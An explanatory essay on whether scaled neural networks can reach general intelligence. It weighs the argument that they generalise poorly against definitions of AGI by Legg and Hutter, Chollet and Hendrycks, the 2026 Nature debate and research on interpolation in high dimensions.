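# Whether scaled neural networks can reach general intelligence, and the argument that they generalise poorly

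## The argument and the systems it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle the range of problems humans can, including unfamiliar ones. Since about 2020, the leading AI companies have pursued it mainly by scaling, which means building larger neural networks and training them on more data with more computing power. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Most of the dispute over whether scaling can produce AGI concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

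Critics of scaling argue that neural networks generalise poorly, meaning that they perform badly on cases that were not in their training data. They see the large amount of data the networks need as a sign of this weakness, and conclude that more scale will not produce general intelligence. This poor-generalisation argument dates back to the 1990s, when networks were much smaller.

### How developers make a large model

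A neural network turns an input into numbers, combines them with its own adjustable numbers, called parameters, through many layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes what a network learns as a mapping, such as from an image to the label "car" or from speech sounds to words. A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and predicts, about three quarters of an English word.

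Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, starts from random parameters and a huge body of text. Suppose the text contains the sentence "One dozen eggs cost three dollars, so two dozen cost six." The network receives everything before the last word and gives "six" a probability of 0.02. Its loss, the measure of how badly it predicted, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.7, and complete certainty would give 0. The back-propagation algorithm then works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Over a text of $T$ tokens, training pushes down the average

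$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answers.

One sentence about eggs changes the parameters very little. But the web holds an enormous number of prices, recipes and school exercises, and a network that predicts all of them well must have learned something that works like doubling. A central question in the dispute is whether that something is the rule itself or a patchwork of familiar cases. Even so, the pretrained model is not yet much use for sums, because it continues text and may well follow an arithmetic question with another one, as a worksheet would.

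Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or graded tasks, makes the skill usable. Developers collect questions with worked solutions and train the model on them with the same next-token loss. They then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the model must work out how many rolls remain after a baker makes 14 trays of 12 and throws 9 rolls away. It might write eight solutions, and a program compares the final number in each with the correct answer, 159. If three match, training makes the tokens in those three more probable and the tokens in the other five less so.

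This kind of training strengthens a model's correct attempts, so it can help only if the model already has some chance of reaching the right answer, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He says companies therefore pay human experts to write example solutions in one field after another. Patel also writes that a student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training algorithm has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

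A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, the text that the user supplies. This is called in-context learning. For example, a user might explain that a "clutch" means seven eggs and ask how many eggs three clutches hold. The model can apply the definition without any change to its parameters, but by default the definition does not carry over to the next conversation.

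Commercial laboratories publish little about their training runs, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full development of a model with 32 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are much larger, at roughly 5 trillion parameters by Patel's estimate, but the steps in Olmo 3's development follow a representative order.

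| Stage | Training material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text and academic documents | about 44 days |
| Midtraining | two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day |
| Fine-tuning | worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | about 9 days |

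After a further round of reinforcement learning, the model scored 78.1 per cent on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students. Its predecessor of the same size, Olmo 2, scored 0.9 per cent. The developers had changed the data at every stage, so nobody can credit the whole gain to reinforcement learning. On PopQA, a test of knowledge about often obscure people and things, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. A critic could cite this drop, since the largest gains came where the developers had aimed their training. Yet the score on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, rose from 77.1 to 86.4, which is more than one would expect from narrow training in mathematics.

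### The five premises

The poor-generalisation argument runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence masters new tasks from little experience.
2. Deep networks do well only on cases close to their training data.
3. Their need for huge data sets is a symptom of this.
4. Neither larger models nor fine-tuning removes the defect.
5. No data set can cover everything a general intelligence must handle.

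Therefore scaled networks will not become generally intelligent.

This argument is a reconstruction, and different critics rely on different parts of it. Marcus comes closest to making the whole argument in *Breaking news*, an older newsletter post. In one paragraph, he claims that networks have trouble beyond the space around their training examples (premise 2), that this is why they need so much data (premise 3), and that "there will never be enough data; there will always be outliers" (premise 5). He grants that the models are not literal look-up tables and generalise to some degree, but he thinks they don't generalise enough. Patel's essay has a counterpart to premise 1. It opens with sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, as one definition of intelligence.

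The argument depends mostly on premises 2, 4 and 5. If networks fail far from their training data, if nothing in the present method fixes this, and if some of what a general intelligence must do will always be far from that data, then some failures are permanent. Under premise 1, those failures disqualify the networks from general intelligence. People also meet tasks that nothing has prepared them for, and they usually respond by learning the task on the spot.

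Premise 3 is a diagnosis, and the argument could hold without it. A learner might need a great deal of data because it starts from random parameters, yet generalise well after training on it. The amount of data needed also varies. Ettinger and colleagues report that their model comes close to Qwen 3 32B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, after training on roughly one sixth as many tokens. This shows that a raw token count is a poor measure of how badly a network generalises. It does not show that networks need little data, because one sixth is still a very large number of tokens and some of the later training material consists of synthetic worked solutions.

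The word "close" in premise 2 also needs care. As a training set grows, more of the world is close to something in it, and if a critic calls every success "close" after the fact, no result can refute the premise.

### From even numbers to the age of scaling

Premise 2 comes from experiments that Marcus ran in 1997. By Marcus's account, he trained small networks, with no more than three layers, on the identity function $f(x)=x$, whose output equals its input. The networks received each number in binary, with one input node per digit. He trained them only on even numbers, then tested them on both even and odd numbers. They gave the correct output for the even numbers they had seen and for some they had not, but they failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15, for example, a network would output 14.

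Given 1111 (15 in binary), the network returned 1110 (14). It copied the digits that had varied in training and left the last digit at zero, as it had been in every training example. Marcus called the region around the training examples the training space, and found that adding nodes or layers did not enable a network to generalise beyond it. Earlier training on odd numbers in a different context did not help either.

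Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, generalised the result. He argued that the two kinds of network then most popular in cognitive psychology could represent universal rules such as identity but could not learn to extend them outside the training space. He acknowledged that the pairs (2,2), (4,4), (6,6) and (8,8) do not prove that 7 goes with 7, because a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits them equally well. The network's answer was therefore logically valid, but it differed from a person's, which Marcus considered a serious fault because he was assessing these networks as models of the human mind. This matters for AGI too, but the lesson is harder to apply there because people have years of experience with numbers before they see such a puzzle, and his networks had almost none.

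By 2018 much deeper networks could recognise objects in photographs and play Atari games. Marcus set out ten concerns about them that year, one of which was that they needed so much data. He wrote that people who are told a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have one. By contrast, the landmark image-recognition network of 2012 needed about a million labelled pictures to learn roughly a thousand categories.

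Another concern was weak transfer from one situation to another. Researchers at the company Vicarious took a network that had learned the brick-breaking game Breakout and changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and the network failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Marcus saw both results as further examples of the even-number failure. He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. He also considered systems that learn by predicting the next frame of a video, a method similar to today's pretraining, and expected them to still need a lot of data.

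Some of this is now out of date. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried using deep learning to answer questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now routinely answer such questions. He also wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, but in-context learning at least looks like one. His broader conjecture, that the scattered failures have a single cause that persists however large the network becomes, is still open.

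The scaling programme was a bet against that conjecture. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The same year, researchers published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. More data and computing power would reliably yield a better model, he said, whereas research might yield nothing.

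Sutskever dated this age of scaling roughly from 2020 to 2025 and thought it was over. He accepted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but did not believe it would transform everything. He saw the fundamental problem as that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this obvious and gave analogies, including one about two programming students, but no measurement. The remark was still more credible than it would have been from an outside critic, because he had helped to build the scaled systems. His conclusion was milder than Marcus's. He argued that people show better generalisation is possible, so some principle of machine learning must remain to be found, and he did not rule out that neural networks would embody it.

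The dispute resumed in June 2026. Patel doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient over the last few years. He thought developers had mostly widened the training distribution, which is the range of cases the training data come from and how often each occurs. He took the speed at which open models catch up with closed ones as a sign of this, because a rival can collect data from a public model's answers but cannot learn training tricks from them. This evidence is suggestive at best, since training tricks also spread through publications and people who change jobs.

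On the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche took the other side in a post and in the discussion under it. He objected to comparing an experienced person with a network that starts from nothing. He argued that the thirty hours a person spends learning to drive are fine-tuning, after about two decades of pretraining. He agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but did not expect them to look exotic. He gave a chance of about 60 per cent that a far larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tested this.

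Patel replied that even if pretraining stands in for everything that evolution and childhood give a person, an educated adult does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. A pretrained model, he claimed, needs something like that for each added skill. This bears directly on premise 4, but his evidence is job advertisements for expert data writers and the revenue of the firms that hire them. These show what companies choose to buy, which may be more than a model needs.

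### More data than any person sees

Both camps accept that current models are trained on far more language than any human encounters, at least fifty thousand times as much by Patel's figures, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

One use is to argue that breadth can replace efficient learning. Patel observes that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never have a career. A model can do this, and its developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Much office work consists of common tasks, which companies can deliberately add to the training distribution. Someone who argues this way can accept premise 2 entirely. The argument depends on coverage, the share of tasks met in use that lie close to something in the training data. With high enough coverage, users would seldom encounter the model's weakness on tasks far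 from that data. This challenges premise 5, and also premise 1, since a system that already knows how to do nearly everything has less need to learn quickly.

The opposite use starts from what models have failed to learn from their data. Sutskever told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes that models make. On this reasoning, if trillions of tokens have not produced that kind of understanding, more of the same data will not either. This supports premise 4.

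Neither inference follows from the data gap alone. Companies can afford inefficient training, so they can pay to cover common tasks, but this doesn't show how much real work consists of such tasks. Patel himself thinks that software engineers deal daily with problems far from the training data, and he would bet on more demand for human engineers in 2028 than in 2026. The pessimistic inference also needs more support, because a model that still makes mistakes after thirty trillion tokens may make fewer after sixty trillion, or after thirty trillion better ones. The critic has to show that more or better data would not reduce the remaining errors.

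Both could also be partly right. Patel reports that the laboratories plan to handle the harder jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Premise 1 could then be true, and today's networks could lack what it requires, but broad and inefficient training could still lead to a system that has it. Patel left for a later essay the question of whether systems that learn slowly can do that research.

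## What counts as general intelligence

Premise 1 is that a general intelligence masters new tasks from little experience. Whether this is true depends on how general intelligence is defined. Competence definitions are based on how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, with little regard for how it came to perform well. Efficiency definitions are based on how readily a system acquires skills it does not yet have. A large network trained on much of the web could do very well by the competence standard and badly by the efficiency standard.

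### Competence definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems can meet this definition however they learned the work, and even if they can't learn anything else. The definition is easy to understand but hard to apply, because "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and because the work that people will pay for changes once machines can do part of it.

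Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical definition. Their informal version is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with further observations and rewards. The formal measure is

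$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The intelligence $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$ is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect to earn in every environment $\mu$ in the set $E$ of those that a computer could simulate. The total expected reward $V$ in each environment is never more than 1, and its weight shrinks as the environment gets more complex. The complexity $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about 1 in a million.

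The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. Some weighting is necessary, because an unweighted sum over infinitely many environments could be infinite. But these weights let a few very simple environments dominate the score. The measure is also hard to use. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that it is only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the true value, but no one can confirm that it has reached it.

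This measures performance, but it rewards learning. Suppose that two equally simple environments each have a left button and a right button and allow ten presses. In the first, each left press gives a reward of 0.1 and right presses give nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in. An agent that always presses left scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that starts with left but switches after one unrewarded press scores 1 and 0.9. If it needs five unrewarded presses before it switches, it scores 1 and 0.5. No fixed habit works in every environment, so a high score across all of them requires quick adaptation. However, the formula ignores everything that happened before the test, so an agent is not penalised for having already trained on trillions of tokens.

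More than thirty researchers, including Marcus, proposed a more practical competence definition in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from about a century of human test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper leaves out physical skills and does not claim to predict how much work a system could automate.

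| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores don't cover models newer than GPT-5, and they are uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. One would expect that zero from a model whose parameters don't change during use.

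The zero also means that Hendrycks and colleagues include part of premise 1 in their definition. A system that was perfect at everything else but could not store new memories would score only 90. The on-the-spot reasoning section also tests learning, by having the system infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. These requirements are modest, though. The memory tasks include remembering the gist of a story and sticking to a user's corrections over time, which require much less than learning a profession does.

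Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten domains equally. A system with 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage would still get 9 points for its speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. He adds that many current models compensate for missing memory storage with very long prompts or searches of an external store. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average because it lets strength in one domain make up for a complete absence of ability in another. The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58, but multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give zero.

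Both objections are good reasons not to conclude that a score of 57 means a system is more than halfway to AGI. They don't affect the pass mark, because a system can reach 100 only with full marks in every domain.

A bigger limitation for the poor-generalisation argument is that the profile measures breadth across domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper comparing definitions of AGI, distinguishes breadth from success on cases outside the training distribution. A model could gain many of the points through better coverage of ordinary test material, without any change in how it handles unfamiliar cases.

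### Efficiency definitions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. He argues that skill, the output of this process, is the wrong thing to measure. With unlimited experience, or enough knowledge built in by its designers, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise.

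His full formula contains weights for different tasks and an average over possible courses of training. For systems that reach the same level of skill, its core is

$$\text{intelligence}\;\sim\;\text{average over tasks of}\;\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Chollet defines generalisation difficulty, priors and experience in terms of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program a learner could not get from the best solution to the training cases alone. It is zero if whatever works in training also works in the test. Priors are the share of the solution the learner contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale.

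Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and two systems both start with priors of 0.1. One masters the task after experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The other needs experience of 0.5 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. If the second system's designers had built in half the solution, so that it started with priors of 0.5 and needed experience of only 0.1, it would still score 1. Designers therefore cannot raise the score simply by moving knowledge from training into the starting state.

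Patel and Knoche disagree over whether pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood. In Chollet's formula, it makes no difference whether pretraining counts as priors or as experience, because both are in the denominator. The same is true of whatever evolution has given people. Chollet therefore wants to compare general AI with people from similar starting knowledge, and his ARC puzzles are an attempt to do that.

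Under Chollet's formula, the data gap also supports the critics' case less than they might expect. A model that trains on tens of thousands of times as much text as a person reads is not necessarily tens of thousands of times less intelligent, because the formula counts as experience only information that is relevant to the task and that the system has not already absorbed. The thousandth web page about a famous battle adds many tokens but perhaps no experience for a reader who remembers the first 999. Nobody can calculate the real ratio of intelligence, because nobody can find the shortest program for a task such as practising law.

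People probably also mean more by intelligence than efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive idea reduces to it. An elderly judge, for example, may now find new technology hard to learn but still reason superbly about the law. Most people would call her very intelligent, based on how she reasons now as well as how fast she once learned.

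### Three hard cases

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of competence, a machine that a user could not tell from a person in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in that time. After each remark the user types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

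Nobody could build this machine. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. But a definition should still classify it correctly. If the table covered every task, not just conversation, it would count as intelligent under any definition based purely on performance. Legg and Hutter's measure would give it the same score as a thinking machine that always responded the same way, because their agent is a rule that links each history of observations to an action. Chollet's definition gives the table a low score, because its makers supplied every solution in advance. On the task in the example above, its priors would be 1 and its experience 0, so it would score 0.6, compared with 2 and 1 for the two learners.

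A system that equalled the best specialists in every existing field but needed thousands of examples to learn anything new would fare differently under these definitions. It would meet the charter's definition if it could work autonomously and its developers could retrain it as jobs changed. It would fall short of 100 on the profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, because some tasks require remembering things after one presentation. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it would do well wherever its knowledge applied and lose reward elsewhere. It would score poorly on Chollet's measure, although a hospital or law firm might prefer it to any human employee.

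The third case comes from Sutskever, who told Patel that a first superintelligence might resemble a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn, and could become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted this with a machine that can already do every job, and Sutskever agreed that he meant a mind that can *learn* to do every job. He thinks the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and then overshot its target. He said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

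| Case | OpenAI's charter | Legg and Hutter | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with every answer | qualifies | top score | qualifies | low score |
| Expert in every field who learns slowly | qualifies | mixed | falls short on learning tasks | low score |
| Gifted fifteen-year-old who knows little | not yet | high score | falls short on knowledge | high score |

In the charter's column, the entries for the table and the expert assume that the system can act autonomously. Whether the fifteen-year-old meets the charter's definition depends on when it is assessed. It would fail on the day of its release and might pass after some years of work, without any improvement in its ability to learn. This seems odd if AGI is a kind of mind, but it makes sense if the definition is meant to mark when machines can replace most workers.

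If general intelligence means efficiency, Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, and only the amount of experience allowed remains to be specified. If it means competence, the premise may or may not hold, depending partly on the tasks. Developers can prepare a slow learner for nearly all the tasks if these stay the same for long periods, but if many arise for the first time during the work, competence requires learning on the spot. Legg and Hutter's measure comes closest to requiring this, since its agents face every computable environment without knowing which one they are in, though most jobs are less varied than that.

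The poor-generalisation argument fails if its definition of general intelligence changes partway through. Under Chollet's definition, premise 1 needs almost no support, but the conclusion is only that scaled networks will not be efficient learners. A company could accept that and still expect to automate most office work. Under the charter's definition, the conclusion has much larger consequences, but premise 1 needs evidence that a large share of valuable work is too new or too particular to prepare for.

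### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, that scaled networks have already reached AGI. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. In their view, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field or work the way a human mind does.

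Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first, the Turing-test tier, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study at the same university in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real people. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman tier, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and see no reason to require the third, which hardly any person reaches.

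They also answer the objection that language models need far more data than children do. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level, they write, is just as good a player as one who reached it in a year. This is true of chess, but if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the one who learned chess in a year to improve faster. Premise 1 is about that expectation. The analogy shows that slow learning is compatible with great skill, but not that it is compatible with general intelligence, unless one has already adopted a competence definition.

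The philosopher Elisa Freschi gave another reason for doubt in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. She argued that a child learns from so much less data than a model that the two must be doing different things. On her view, the child recognises a pattern, while the model depends on the quantity of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, asked why sparser data should make the two processes incommensurable. Freschi's inference is another form of premise 3, and it needs independent evidence about what the model has learned.

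Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) soon replied in *Nature* with *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, in which they contend that the claim confuses performance on tests with intelligence. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, explains that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Benchmarks isolate narrow abilities, and developers increasingly train on the tests or on synthetic material that closely resembles them. The three cite a study of medical models that became unstable after minor changes but stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models were relying on something else.

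Much of the reply does not address what the commentary argued. Benchmark success does not entail general intelligence, but Chen and colleagues claimed only that evidence accumulates, as it does when people judge one another. The critics also fault current models for lacking persistent goals of their own, but the commentary explicitly denies that intelligence requires autonomy and compares a language model to an oracle that speaks only when consulted. No experiment can settle whether the word "general" should cover such a system. OpenAI's charter would exclude it, because it defines artificial general intelligence in terms of "highly autonomous systems".

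In their reply, the critics also present Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, but that measure depends only on behaviour, and they object to definitions based on behaviour because the same behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a comparison in which people and language models often gave news sources the same ratings, but the models stayed confident where people held back for lack of evidence. If the critics accept Legg and Hutter's measure, they should argue that current models would behave badly in many environments. The models' inner workings would then matter as a clue to that behaviour. In the study of news ratings, for example, the difference in confidence would lead to different behaviour in other cases.

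A second letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), relies entirely on inner workings. Vannacci argues that we have no alternative explanation of human thought, while the known process of optimising token prediction is enough to explain a language model's outputs. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that this process could not fully explain. No computer program could meet that condition, because every output of a program follows from its operations. The argument also treats a description of the training method as an explanation of what training produced. A network that learned by predicting tokens could have found the rule for doubling or memorised many cases of it.

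Tim Maudlin made a stronger version of the point in the discussion on Daily Nous. He argued that a giant lookup table shows that good outputs are not the same thing as intelligence, even though the table would be impossibly large. This is a sound objection to defining intelligence by performance, but it is weaker against real networks, which are far too small to store an answer to everything and must compute at least some of what they produce. Maudlin also argued that knowing where an answer came from should affect what we infer from it. We trust a glance at the fruit in a shop, he said, but we would stop if we knew that somebody had been making convincing imitations.

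The two sides disagree mainly about how well test results show that a model can handle new problems. A contract law exam works for people because a candidate who answers thirty questions correctly has probably not seen them before and could answer others. A language model may have trained on questions much like all thirty, so the same mark is weaker evidence that it could answer others. Chen and colleagues can point to olympiad problems, which are new every year. Their critics can respond that these problems are of a familiar kind, with thousands of published solutions. The critics also say that when models solved open mathematical problems, they mostly searched and recombined existing techniques. Much human mathematics is done the same way, so that alone cannot disqualify a model, but it leaves open how far a model can go when the existing techniques are not enough.

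## What generalisation means and why networks generalise at all

How well a good exam mark predicts performance on new problems depends on how those problems differ from the old ones. Critics who say networks generalise poorly don't all mean the same thing. Marcus tested his networks on numbers unlike any in their training, whereas Patel complains mostly about how many examples a model needs. A network can do well in one of these respects and badly in the other.

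### What "generalises poorly" can mean

The easiest test of generalisation uses new cases from the training distribution. A developer might train a network on 50,000 photographs chosen at random from a labelled set of 60,000, then test it on the other 10,000. The test photographs are new to the network but show the same kinds of object in roughly the same proportions. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, theorists assume that all cases, in training and afterwards, are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error rates on the training cases and on further draws. A network that gets 1 per cent of its training photographs wrong and 6 per cent of new ones has a gap of 5 percentage points.

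Under a distribution shift, the cases a network meets in use come from a different range than its training cases, or from the same range with different frequencies. The Breakout network that Marcus cited passed the mild test by playing the ordinary game, but it failed once researchers changed the height of the paddle.

Some new cases combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a network learns to describe pictures from thousands of brightly lit red cubes and blue spheres. It might cope with dim pictures, which are a shift, but still call a blue cube red because every cube in its training was red. Chollet's ARC puzzles test something like this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small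 network from scratch on about a thousand of these puzzles. He says that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, although each puzzle has its own rule. His network scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on its successor, ARC-AGI-2.

Transfer means that training on one task helps with another. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) mentions a language model that had learned only to continue text but could forecast series of measurements about as well as purpose-built systems. But good forecasts from a system that contains a language model do not prove transfer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, reports that when researchers removed the language model from three widely cited forecasting systems, the systems did as well or better. They could forecast new data, but the researchers detected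 no benefit from the earlier training on text.

Sample efficiency is a separate matter, because it concerns how much data a learner needs, not how far its skill extends. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network of 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took about four hours on one graphics processor. The network learned efficiently enough to solve about 76 per cent of the original public evaluation set, but it solved about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 and can do nothing except grid puzzles. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay from 2024, claims that networks in general need enormous amounts of pretraining data, yet seem to learn about as efficiently as people in narrow comparisons, such as training on a child-sized data set. If that is right, needing a lot of data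 is weak evidence of poor generalisation, which is a problem for premise 3.

People also confuse generalisation with reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds on the kind of case it can handle. Imagine a puzzle solver that chooses the correct move 99 per cent of the time, on familiar and unfamiliar boards alike. It has no generalisation gap, but if one wrong move ruins a game, it will complete an 88-move solution only about 41 per cent of the time, since $0.99^{88}\approx 0.41$. A system can also be unreliable because irrelevant details affect it. In one experiment that Rezaee reports, researchers gave a model the same graph (a set of points and the links between them) and the same question, and varied only how they worded the description of the graph. Accuracy changed by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. The boundary between the two problems isn't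 sharp, because a critic could fairly call an unusual wording a small distribution shift. Still, a model that sometimes answers the same question correctly and sometimes wrongly has a different problem from one that always fails on odd numbers.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics often state premise 2 in geometric terms, saying that networks can interpolate between their training examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them. The distinction is clear when each input is a single number. If a network has learned the prices of flats between 30 and 100 square metres, it must interpolate to price a flat of 60 square metres and extrapolate to price one of 200.

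When each training example consists of two numbers, the examples can be plotted as points on a page. A rubber band stretched around them would enclose their convex hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard definition, by which a model interpolates when a new case lies inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates otherwise. The definition works in any number of dimensions. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in 3,072 dimensions.

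In so many dimensions, hardly any points fall inside the hull. A point is outside if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and 3,072 dimensions offer a vast number of directions. Nearly all of a high-dimensional shape's volume also lies close to its surface. If a ball in 100 dimensions shrinks by 5 per cent in radius, it keeps only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, of its volume. For this reason, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out, even new cases from the training distribution require extrapolation.

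Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about $N$ points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that another point lands inside their hull approaches 1 if $N$ is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$, and 0 if it is smaller. In 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. Photographs aren't spread evenly through a ball, so they also measured real data. They took the 512 numbers that a trained image network uses internally to represent each picture, kept 10, 20 or 30 of them at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

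| Data set | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They concluded that today's networks almost always extrapolate in this sense, and that doing so does not predict failure, since some of these networks perform extremely well.

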